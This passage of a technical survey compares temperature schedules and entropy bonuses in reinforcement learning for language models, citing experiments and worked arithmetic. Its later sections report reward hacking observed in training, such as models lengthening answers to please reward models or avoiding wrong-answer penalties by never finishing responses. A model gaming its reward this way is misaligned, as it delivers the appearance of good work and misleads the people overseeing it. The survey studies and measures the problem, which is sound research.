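The choice of temperature also matters in experiments on learned preferences, though not always in the direction this arithmetic predicts. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compares several methods on summarising Reddit posts and reports that DPO did better as the evaluation temperature fell, while PPO did worse. The suggested explanation is that PPO was trained at a temperature of 1.0 and did worse when evaluated away from it. Testing every trained model at several evaluation temperatures, including its own training temperature, would show how much of a difference comes from training.

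## Experiments that change or mix temperatures

A constant training temperature has to suit every token, every prompt and every stage of a run. Several groups have instead varied the temperature within a response, between responses to the same prompt, or over the course of training. Another approach is to raise entropy again after it has collapsed. All the experiments below use verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics.

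### Cooling within a response

*Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Exploratory Annealed Decoding (EAD), which starts each response at a temperature above 1 and lowers it token by token. The idea is that early tokens determine the approach to a problem, while later tokens carry it out and mostly need to be correct.

Their evidence for this is a forking experiment on a Llama 3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They branched off new continuations at different points in its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and took a majority vote. Early branches gave more accurate votes than late ones. This shows that early choices matter, but a late branch also keeps any earlier mistake, so it would probably do worse at any temperature. Yang and colleagues also argue that average entropy must fall from each token to the next. It fell with position in the model they measured,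 but it need not do so in general, because a response can open with a stock phrase and only then choose a method.

The temperature at token $t$ is

$$T_t = \max\{1 + T_{\max} - e^{t/d},\; T_{\min}\}, \qquad d = \min(25 + 5s,\; 40{,}000),$$

where $s$ is the training step. $T_{\max}$ is 1.2. $T_{\min}$ is 0.1 for the two smaller models and 0.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one, which produced plausible but wrong solutions when the temperature fell too low. The table applies the formula with $T_{\min} = 0.1$. It leaves out a rule that holds the first few tokens at 1.0, since these are often boilerplate.

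| Training step | Token 10 | Token 100 | Token 200 | Token 500 | Token 1,000 | Average over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

EAD lowers the temperature over the course of each response. It does so more slowly as training goes on, because responses tend to get longer and long stretches at a very low temperature cause repetition. The slower cooling also makes the average temperature rise steeply over training, so comparing EAD with constant temperatures can't show whether the cooling within each response or the rise across the run helps.

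Yang and colleagues compared EAD with constant temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. In their plotted curves, EAD reached a higher pass@16 than the constant temperatures. Its lead was smaller with 16 rollouts per prompt, which is expected if extra rollouts also widen the search. EAD also improved majority voting on models with no further training, so part of its benefit comes from better samples.

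EAD samples at a changing temperature but computes the loss at a temperature of 1, which creates the mismatch described earlier. To correct it, Yang and colleagues weight each response by the ratio of its probability at a temperature of 1 to its probability under the sampler, up to a cap. Without the correction, EAD's early advantage on the worst of 16 answers faded during training.

Another team found almost no gain from EAD over a constant temperature. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. EAD scored 29.4% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 39.7% on the 4-billion one, while a constant temperature of 1.2 scored 29.4% and 39.6%. This is weak evidence against the original method, because their version of EAD reverses how the cooling changes over training. It starts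 with no cooling and cools faster as training proceeds, eventually reaching a temperature of 0.1 about a tenth of the way into an average response.

### Temperatures set by entropy

A token's position is only a rough guide to whether the model has several plausible options for it. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty instead. Before sampling each token, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and compares it with the entropies of recent tokens. It samples at a high temperature if the entropy falls in the top $k$ per cent, and at a low one otherwise.

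Raising the temperature only for uncertain tokens could keep the variety while avoiding most of the errors that a higher temperature causes on near-certain tokens. Suppose a response contains 1,000 near-certain tokens, each with a single wrong alternative that has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1. The chance of sampling no wrong tokens is 37%. At a temperature of 1.2, each wrong alternative has a probability of 0.32%, and that chance drops to 4%.

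Zhuang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DAPO. The entropy rule averaged 26.7% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for a constant temperature of 1.2 and 23.1% for 1.0. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 17.5% at a constant 1.2. On AIME 2025, average accuracy rose slightly, but pass@256 was only 40.5%, compared with 53.3% at a constant 1.2 and 44.4% for the untrained model. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger exploration, but it seems more likely that training narrowed the model's range of solutions, since it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the untrained model did.

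The method was less reliable on long reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the researchers sampled the most uncertain 40% of tokens at a temperature of 1.2 and the rest at 1.0, and combined this with an existing method that limits updates to low-entropy tokens. Accuracy kept up with the baseline for about 100 steps and then fell sharply, although the training reward did not fall.

They also tested the loss temperature directly, which is rarely done. One run computed the loss at the temperature used to sample each token, and the other used a fixed base temperature. The matched run was more accurate and more stable, especially early in training, as the earlier analysis of mismatched temperatures would predict.

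### Several temperatures for one prompt

Zhuang and colleagues also tried sampling the responses to each prompt at several temperatures, mainly to reduce the risk of choosing a bad one. On an easier set of mathematics problems, training at a constant temperature worked well only below about 1.4. A mix of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 matched the fastest constant temperature early in training and overtook it at step 95.

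Mixes of mostly very high temperatures still worked if one temperature was sensible. Combining 1.0 with four temperatures from 1.8 to 2.1 matched the best constant temperature, and combining it with four from 2.8 to 3.1 lowered accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.51. The GRPO formula may explain why. Suppose a prompt gets one response at each of five temperatures and the four hot ones are gibberish. If the response at 1.0 is right, its advantage is 2 and the others get −0.5. If it is wrong, all five rewards are equal and the prompt provides no signal. The model thus learns from the correct responses at 1.0, while most of the computation produces text that teaches it little except to avoid gibberish.

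In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use a cool response to adjust how much credit the hot ones get. Their method, Temperature-Grouped Reinforcement Learning, draws one response at 0.3 and three at 1.2 for each prompt, after 20 warm-up steps with every response at 1.2. It computes advantages over all four responses but updates the model only on the three hot ones, with a loss temperature of 1.2. If two of the three hot responses are right and the cool one is wrong, the hot responses get advantages of 1, 1 and −1. If the cool one is also right, they get 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so correct hot responses get less credit when cautious sampling also succeeds.

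TGRL then divides this credit among tokens. At each position, it computes the next-token probabilities at temperatures 0.3 and 1.2 from the same logits and measures the difference between them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Tokens with a larger divergence get more weight, and the weights average one over each response.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.

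| Training method | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at 0.3 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| GRPO at 1.2 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| Mixed temperatures, equal token weights | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| Mixed temperatures, unequal token weights (full TGRL) | 69.4 | 70.2 |

Mixing temperatures added 1.2 to 1.6 points over GRPO at temperature 1.2, and weighting the tokens added another 1.2 to 2.4. DAPO without mixing scored 68.0 and 68.6, so mixing alone was no better than switching to a stronger algorithm. The comparison lacks a run with the token weights but a single sampling temperature, which could show whether the weights depend on the low-temperature response.

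Lin and colleagues interpret the reward gap between hot and cool responses as a measure of what exploration gains on a prompt. But the cool response is sampled independently of the hot ones, so without the division by the standard deviation, adding its reward to the baseline would change individual updates but not their average. The benefit of adding it must come from something else, such as less noisy updates or a different weighting of prompts. For example, if all three hot responses succeed and the cool one fails, each hot response gets an advantage of 0.58, while GRPO on the hot responses alone would give zero.

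Lin and colleagues also varied the hot temperature from 0.8 to 1.6 while keeping the cool one at 0.3. Results were worse only at 0.8, and they conclude that the method needs a sufficiently wide gap between the temperatures. When the two temperatures are close, hot and cool responses succeed about equally often, and random variation is much larger than the difference between them. At a success rate near 50%, the difference in success rate measured from one cool and three hot responses has a standard deviation of 0.58, so a true gain of a few percentage points can't be detected on any one prompt. The token weights are also less informative because the token distributions are more alike. For the earlier choice between A, B and C, the divergence from the distribution at 0.3 is 0.11 nats at a temperature of 1.2 and 0.06 at 0.8.

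TGRL updates the model only on hot responses, so lowering the hot temperature to 0.8 also lowers the training temperature, which may be a simpler explanation for the result. Changing the cool temperature while holding the hot one at 1.2 would separate the two effects.

### Schedules over a training run

The simplest schedules raise the temperature by a fixed rule to offset falling entropy. Zhuang and colleagues found that adding 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a smooth linear rise, while adding 0.05 every 25 steps did worse. They suggest that frequent small increases give the model too little time to settle. But the linear rise, which has the same average rate as the other two schedules, gives the model even less time, so the difference may just be noise.

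In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) use rewards to choose the temperature. Their method, TAMPO, keeps a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. At each step, it samples one of them, generates eight responses to each prompt at that temperature, and updates the model with GRPO. It then scores all ten temperatures using only those responses.

The scoring relies on the fact that a response is usually most likely at one particular temperature. With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 for tokens A, B and C, a response with eight As and two Bs is most likely at about 0.6, and one with six As, three Bs and one C at about 1.2. TAMPO computes the log-probability of response $i$ at every candidate temperature $T_k$ and converts these into shares $w_i(T_k)$ that sum to one. With $A_i$ as the response's advantage and $N$ responses in the batch, the score is

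$$\text{score}(T_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, w_i(T_k).$$

If the second response earned an above-average reward and the first earned a below-average one, a temperature of 1.2 would gain credit and 0.6 would lose it. TAMPO smooths the scores over steps, subtracts the lowest score from each, and rescales the results into probabilities. Temperatures score higher when they make currently successful responses likely. The model may learn more at other temperatures, because it can learn more from a rare success than from a common one.

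Dang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 200 steps and evaluated every model at a temperature of 1.0. TAMPO first favoured temperatures around 1.3, then gradually shifted to lower ones.

| Training temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| 1.2 | 41.6 | 61.1 |
| 1.5 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Linear rise from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| TAMPO | 44.5 | 63.8 |

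TAMPO beat the best constant temperature by 1.9 points, but its own pass@1 score varied by 3.6 points, from 40.9 to 44.5, when the amount of smoothing or the rule for sampling a temperature changed. The six versions averaged 42.6, the same as a constant temperature of 1.5. Each score is an average over five benchmarks. One of them, AIME, has only 30 problems, so a single AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points.

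Later tests by other teams had mixed results. Lin and colleagues measured a score of 68.0 for TAMPO on Qwen3-14B, one point above GRPO at a temperature of 1.2. Zhou and colleagues found that TAMPO scored 0.8 to 1.1 points below a constant temperature of 1.2, though they used different settings for the sampling rule.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, IntroLLM, learns to set the temperature for each token. A small network takes the language model's internal state as input and determines whether to change the temperature. If so, it draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. After a program checks the answers, the trainer updates the language model using a loss that includes each token's recorded temperature. It then updates the small network with the same advantages it used for the language model, so temperature choices that led to right answers become more likely.

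IntroLLM averaged 30.5% and 40.9% on the two Qwen3 models, 1.1 and 1.3 points above a constant temperature of 1.2. On the larger model, its pass@8 was 73.5%, compared with 68.4% for the best constant temperature. Zhou and colleagues evaluated each method with its own temperature rule, so IntroLLM's small network also set temperatures during the test. Some of the gain may come from better decoding rather than better training.

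In simpler versions of IntroLLM, learning the temperature was not enough in itself to beat a constant temperature of 1.2 on both models. On three of the benchmarks, the constant averaged 37.2% on the smaller model and 48.8% on the larger. Choosing one temperature per prompt scored 35.9% and 49.4%, and drawing a new temperature at every token scored 37.8% and 47.9%.

The network did learn a plausible pattern, choosing higher temperatures for harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. Within a response, the average temperature fell, in line with the idea behind EAD. Over training, the average rose, fell and rose again, whereas TAMPO's temperature mostly fell and EAD's formula raises it. The methods therefore give no consistent guidance on whether to raise or lower the temperature during training.

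### Reheating after entropy collapse

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, a different team from the one behind EAD, start from models whose entropy has already collapsed. The obvious remedy is to resume training at a higher temperature. Their alternative builds the higher temperature into the weights:

1. They train with DAPO at a temperature of 1.0 until entropy settles at a low level, below 0.08 nats per token in their runs.
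2. The model generates responses at 1.0. At each token, the trainer divides the logits by 1.2 to get a flatter target distribution.
3. The trainer updates the model to match that target, minimising the KL divergence from the target to the model over the full vocabulary.
4. After at most 15 such steps, once entropy has passed 0.12 nats, ordinary training resumes at 1.0.

If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 98% and 2%, the target is about 96% and 4%. Accuracy on two benchmarks held steady during the reheating. But the trainer recomputes the target from the current model at every step, so the target keeps flattening as the model's distribution does. When Yang and colleagues continued for 31 steps, entropy reached about 2.5 nats. On a base model that had not collapsed, entropy passed 7 nats within 17 steps. The method therefore needs a stopping rule, and the researchers set its thresholds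 by watching their own runs.

The baselines were continued training at temperature 1.0, rollouts at temperature 1.2, a temperature rule based on TAMPO, and two entropy methods. One entropy method adds an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001, and the other gives uncertain tokens a larger advantage. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem.

| Method | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 | 8B accuracy | 8B pass@8 |
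|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO at 1.0 | 29.4 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.6 |
| Entropy bonus | 29.9 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 49.8 |
| Entropy-based advantage | 30.7 | 45.1 | 34.3 | 48.9 |
| Adaptive temperature | 29.7 | 44.1 | 34.7 | 49.9 |
| Rollouts at 1.2 | 30.9 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| Self-distillation | 31.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

Self-distillation scored highest in every column, but raising the rollout temperature to 1.2 produced most of the accuracy gain. The higher temperature added about 1.5 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger, and self-distillation added another 0.6 and 0.7. Rollouts at 1.2 also beat the entropy bonus on all four measures. On the larger model, both entropy methods lowered pass@8, which is surprising for methods meant to preserve variety. Yang and colleagues give only one weight for the bonus, so a different weight might have worked better.

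A variant of this method minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Its gradient is $1 - 1/T$ times the gradient of an entropy bonus, so it raises entropy without using any reward. Its accuracy scores were 31.0 and 36.0, close to those of rollouts at temperature 1.2. On the larger model its pass@8 was only 50.1, which suggests that the way a method restores entropy matters as well as the amount it restores.

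The reheating took 4 to 6 hours on eight GPUs, about 15–17% of the reinforcement learning time, whereas changing the rollout temperature takes no extra time. Reheating may help more when data are scarce. With only 2,048 training prompts, ordinary DAPO became unstable and its reward began to fall after about 200 steps, while the reheated run stayed stable. That experiment did not include a run at temperature 1.2 for comparison.

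### The schedule or a better average temperature

A temperature schedule can beat a constant temperature because it uses high temperatures where they help or because the constant was badly chosen. The table lists the constant temperatures in each comparison and the gain in average single-attempt accuracy over the best of them.

| Method | Constants tested | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| EAD, as retested by Zhou and colleagues | 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.1 |
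| Entropy-triggered temperatures | 1.0, 1.2 | 2.1 |
| TGRL, mixing only | 0.3, 1.2 | 1.2–1.6 |
| TAMPO | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.9 |
| IntroLLM | 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Self-distillation | 1.2, after collapse at 1.0 | 0.6–0.7 |

These searches for the best constant temperature were coarse, with at most three values each. In the experiments of Zhuang, Lin, Dang, Zhou and their colleagues, the hottest constant tested was the best, so a still hotter one might have closed part of the gap with the new methods. IntroLLM could choose temperatures up to 1.5, while the constants it was compared with went no higher than 1.2. The new methods also had more settings to tune. Yang and colleagues tuned EAD's starting temperature, minimum and decay rate on held-out data, and changed the minimum for their largest model.

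A better control would be to train another model with the schedule's temperatures in shuffled order. If the shuffled run did equally well, the order would not matter. A constant temperature chosen to give the same average entropy per token would test whether varying the temperature matters at all. None of these comparisons includes either control. The strongest evidence that placement matters is indirect. When the model is confident about the next token, raising the temperature has no benefit and causes more errors.

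Applying these methods to learned preferences could cause new problems. Suppose a developer using iterative DPO samples responses at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 and pairs the best with the worst. The rejected response will often be the one sampled at 1.3, so DPO may train the model to avoid whatever high temperatures produce, including unusual but good ideas. With a learned reward model, TAMPO would favour temperatures that make high-scoring responses likely, even if the reward model overrates those responses. EAD might be safer than a constant high temperature, because lowering the temperature later in each response should keep the output closer to the fluent text on which reward models train.

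## Experiments with entropy bonuses and reward hacking

Developers use entropy bonuses to prevent entropy collapse, and some hope they also prevent reward hacking, because a model that keeps writing varied responses should be less likely to settle on one trick that the reward model overrates. Experiments on text summaries contradict this hope, while experiments on image generation support it. Both sets of experiments use rewards learned from preferences, as does the work on response length in *ODIN*. The tests of entropy coefficients and the case of falling test accuracy use verifiable rewards, and one experiment rewards the model's own confidence.

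### Entropy in the reward and in the loss

A developer can add entropy to the reward or to the loss, with different effects. In the reward, each sampled response earns a bonus for being unlikely:

$$r'(y) = r(y) - \alpha \ln \pi(y).$$

The average of $-\ln \pi(y)$ over samples is the entropy of whole responses, so this version matches the maximum-entropy objective described earlier. Suppose two 50-token summaries earn the same reward, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −60. With $\alpha = 0.002$ the bonuses are 0.08 and 0.12, so RLOO gives the less likely summary an advantage of 0.04. GRPO would give it an advantage of 1, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. With GRPO, even a tiny bonus in the reward can dominate the update on any prompt where the ordinary rewards are tied.

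When the entropy bonus is a term in the loss, the trainer computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position and follows its gradient directly. This signal is less noisy than one based only on the sampled token, because it uses the whole vocabulary. However, it only flattens the distributions at positions the model has reached, and it gives an early token no credit for leading to a higher-entropy continuation.

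Developers can also raise entropy without a bonus. The best-known way is to raise the upper clipping limit in PPO or GRPO, which is called "clip-higher". Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets a token with a probability of 1% reach 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%. The change helps only less likely tokens, because a token at 90% can't grow by even 20% without exceeding 100%.

A bonus in the reward also favors longer responses, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If each token has a log-probability of −0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, a 50-token response gets a bonus of 2 points and a 100-token response gets 4. Çağatan and Akgün therefore divide the bonus by the number of tokens, making it $-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\ln\pi(y)$.

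### Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether this bonus could replace the KL penalty when a model trains on its own output. They trained open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used RLOO to optimise each model against a learned reward model for about one pass through the data, sampling summaries of up to 53 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's greedy summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. The more than 40 training runs covered six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 and several learning rates.

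| Model size | Entropy bonus, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Overoptimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Stable |
| 6.9B | Overoptimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the 1B model trained stably and beat its supervised starting point. It did about equally well with an entropy coefficient of zero, so the stability came from the low learning rate and the bonus added little. The 2.8B model failed to beat its starting point with any of the six entropy coefficients, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty.

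Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the overoptimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün stress that this link is correlational. The bonus may have pushed the model towards strange text, or the model may have drifted there first and then become less certain of its next token.

To separate these explanations, they reversed the sign of the bonus so that it rewarded low entropy. On the 1B model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, this prevented overoptimisation at coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 did about as well as the KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak, and 0.2 or more stalled learning. This suggests that rewarding entropy contributed to the failure at that size. On the 2.8B model, however, no coefficient worked. Small ones stalled learning and large ones led to overoptimisation, the reverse of the pattern on the 1B model. Oddly, the 2.8B model was also less stable than both the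 smaller and the larger one. Each configuration had only one random seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

Another control tested whether the updates were too large. The KL divergence between successive versions of the model kept growing in the maximum-entropy runs but stayed bounded in the runs with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün cut the clipping range on the 2.8B model from 0.2 to 0.0001, but the divergence still grew and the model still overoptimised. They attribute this to the lack of a term that keeps the model close to the reference model. For example, suppose the trained model gives a 50-token response a log-probability of −1 per token and the reference model gives it −5 per token. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 10 points for this response. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.1 points, however unlikely the response is under the reference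 model.

This example also shows that the entropy bonus was much weaker than the KL penalty. On a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, multiplies the log-probability of the whole response by only 0.01, a fifth of the KL coefficient. The experiments therefore show that a weak bonus can't replace the KL penalty, but they don't show what happens when a developer uses both.

Training on fixed responses does not by itself prevent overoptimisation either. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with SimPO, the offline counterpart of the maximum-entropy objective, the model overoptimised at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with every margin they tried. It did much better at $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

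### Adding entropy while keeping the reference model

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, found that an entropy term reduced reward hacking in diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step. They kept the KL penalty and added entropy with a weight of $\beta\gamma$, for a total entropy weight of $\beta(1+\gamma)$. Slocum and colleagues separate entropy from cross-entropy in the same way. Shekhar and colleagues added the term to three versions of DPO for images and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each. Without the entropy term, D3PO's reward kept rising while its images became repetitive and noisy, and SPO's reward fell and the model never recovered. Training was steadier in both cases with the term.

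The table shows scores from three automatic judges that did not supply the training preferences. Each cell lists the score without the entropy term, then the score with it.

| Method | ImageReward | HPS | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | −0.209 → −0.003 | 0.227 → 0.247 | 5.050 → 4.851 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.139 → 0.333 | 0.262 → 0.273 | 4.711 → 4.721 |
| SPO | 0.191 → 0.585 | 0.266 → 0.287 | 4.702 → 4.679 |

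ImageReward and HPS improved for all three methods, but the aesthetic score fell for two. Ten people rated images for 300 prompts. They found the new versions more diverse and saw little difference in how well the images matched the prompt. The evidence for less reward hacking comes mainly from the reward curves and from inspection of the images.

Offline data does not explain the disagreement with the Pythia results. D3PO and SPO trained on newly generated images that an automatic scorer ranked. Only Diffusion-DPO trained on a fixed set of human preferences, and it showed no early hacking even without the entropy term.

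A more likely explanation is that the reference model stayed in the objective. The entropy term was also much stronger. For SPO, Shekhar and colleagues used $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for a total entropy weight of 0.4. In the earlier example with an 80% majority and a uniform reference model, this weight lowers the odds from about a million to one to 32 to one. The entropy term therefore adds variety but also reduces the reward's influence, as a larger KL coefficient would.

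Suppose an exploit scores 2 points above an honest response but is a million times less likely under the reference model. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ and no entropy term, the optimal policy produces the exploit 485 times as often as the honest response. Adding an entropy bonus with $\gamma = 3$ lowers that ratio to about 5 to 1. Raising $\beta$ to 0.4 instead would make the honest response about 6,700 times as likely as the exploit. Shekhar and colleagues tuned $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for their own versions but left the original methods at their default settings, so we can't tell from their comparison whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well.

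The domain also matters, because a language model can increase its entropy bonus by spreading probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens, while these image models can't increase theirs by making each step noisier. They draw each step from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the trained weights but whose width is fixed, so the entropy of a single step is constant.

Shekhar and colleagues also tried a negative entropy weight, $\gamma = -0.5$, which reduces exploration. Results were generally worse, but SPO started to overfit somewhat later than it did with no entropy term. SPO updates the model only when the rewards of its images differ by more than a threshold. This happens less often when the images are less varied, so the model learned more slowly and took longer to overfit.

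### Why the coefficient is hard to set

Tests with verifiable rewards show that the useful range of an entropy bonus can be narrow. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports experiments on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In preliminary runs, a coefficient of 0.005 in the loss prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. The team then tried five coefficients on a later checkpoint, and none kept entropy stable. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model stopped working, sooner with larger coefficients.

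The training data affected entropy as much as the coefficient did. With a coefficient of 0.001 and identical settings, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. A coefficient taken from a published recipe may therefore have the opposite effect on a new dataset.

The Skywork team's solution was to adjust the coefficient during training. At step $k$, with measured entropy $e_k$, the rule is

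$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + 0.005 & \text{if } e_k < 0.2 \\ c_k - 0.005 & \text{if } e_k > 0.2. \end{cases}$$

Each adjustment to the coefficient is as large as one of the constant coefficients that ruined a run. Such large steps are workable because the rule switches the bonus off whenever entropy is above the target. The rule worked well when the trainer took one or two gradient steps per batch of rollouts, but entropy remained unstable with four. The team suspects that the bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the entire vocabulary.

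A short calculation supports this suspicion. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one next token. Moving 1% of that probability to one sensible alternative raises entropy to 0.056 nats. Spreading the same 1% evenly over 50,000 junk tokens raises it to 0.164 nats, so the entropy bonus is almost three times as large for junk.

Clip-higher does not directly reward junk, but it also works only within a narrow range of settings. With four gradient steps per batch, raising the upper limit from 1.20 to 1.25 or 1.265 prevented early collapse and improved test scores. At 1.28, the value DAPO recommends, entropy rose sharply and test scores did not improve. Taking only one gradient step per batch slowed the fall in entropy without any bonus and eventually gave better scores than two or four steps. Changing the number of prompts per batch or rollouts per prompt had little effect on entropy.

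These experiments show that early entropy collapse can hurt learning, but they don't show that high entropy is a sign of health. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies language-model agents, splits the entropy of a model's reasoning $Z$ across different inputs $X$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ depends on the input $X$, and $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for the same input. A model that picks one of eight stock templates uniformly at random for every problem has $H(Z \mid X) = \ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, but zero mutual information. Its entropy looks healthy even though its reasoning does not depend on the problem. In the RAGEN-2 experiments, mutual information tracked task performance considerably better than entropy.

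### Length hacking and other training settings

Developers have also tried settings other than entropy to reduce reward hacking. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how much they could prevent excessive length, the most familiar form of hacking at the time, by tuning the reinforcement learning stage. They trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler method that needs no value model. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the original model on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 favours long answers, the team plotted its scores against average length and looked for settings that scored higher at the same length.

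A larger KL coefficient limited response length but lowered the win score. A tighter PPO clipping range improved the score at a given length by about 2.5 points. Training on more responses from older versions of the model, which the team had expected to reduce hacking, made responses longer. Capping the reward helped at some thresholds, but it made the best clipping range harder to predict and almost removed the effect of the KL coefficient. The team found no simple rule for choosing these settings together.

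Changing the reward model worked better. The *ODIN* reward model has two outputs, one trained to track length and the other trained to be uncorrelated with length, and developers discard the length output before reinforcement learning. This lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences only from 70.1% to 69.2%, and the resulting models outscored those from the more heavily tuned baselines at most response lengths. Some length bias remained. When the preferred response was the shorter one, the new reward model picked it 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the original.

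A length limit can lead to reward hacking even when a program checks the answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off roughly 40% of responses at the start. These responses have no final answer and normally count as wrong. The team tried excluding them from the updates to avoid penalizing sound but long reasoning. On hard problems, the model could then avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by never finishing. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but more responses ran past the limit and overall accuracy fell. The team considers this a form of reward hacking. It arose from the rule for unfinished responses, which no entropy bonus or temperature could have corrected.

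### When training accuracy stays high and test accuracy falls

A widening gap between training and test scores can look like reward hacking but have another cause. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026; not the IntroLLM team) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 8,500 mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.0. They evaluated each checkpoint twice, once with the model on one GPU and once with it split across two.

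| Training step | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, one GPU | Test accuracy, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| 160 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 76.6 |
| 200 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| 240 | 76.7 | 58.4 | 66.2 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the drop at step 240 as a classic sign of reward hacking. On a test of 500 problems, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points, so a 15-point drop is too large to be sampling noise. But the reward came from an answer checker, and they report no wrong solutions that it accepted. Ordinary overfitting also produces high training accuracy and low test accuracy. By step 240, the model had gone through the training set about 15 times, generating eight responses to each problem on each pass.

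Neither hacking nor memorisation easily explains the 7.8-point difference between using one GPU and two. Splitting a model across GPUs changes only small rounding errors, which should matter little unless the model often assigns nearly equal probabilities to its top tokens.

Another possibility is that the model had adapted to the temperature used in training. On the MATH500 benchmark, the GRPO model scored 73.8% at its training temperature of 1.0, but only 68.4% at 0.6 and 66.8% at 0.1. The untrained model did better at the low temperature, scoring 52.4% at 0.1 and 32.8% at 1.0. Lowering the temperature can reduce accuracy if the model's most likely first step leads to a wrong answer. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 55% chance of starting a problem with a method that fails and a 45% chance of starting with one that works. It solves the problem in 45% of attempts at that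 temperature, but almost never as the temperature approaches zero.

This pattern does not hold for every method. A model trained with RLOO scored 77.6% at temperature 0.1 and 75.4% at 1.0, and doubling the number of GRPO rollouts to 16 made 0.6 the best of these temperatures. Overfitting to the training sampler is therefore a plausible explanation for this run, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it directly. They could have evaluated the final model on its training problems at a lower temperature, where poor results would point to the sampler, and on new problems at 1.0, where poor results would point to memorisation.

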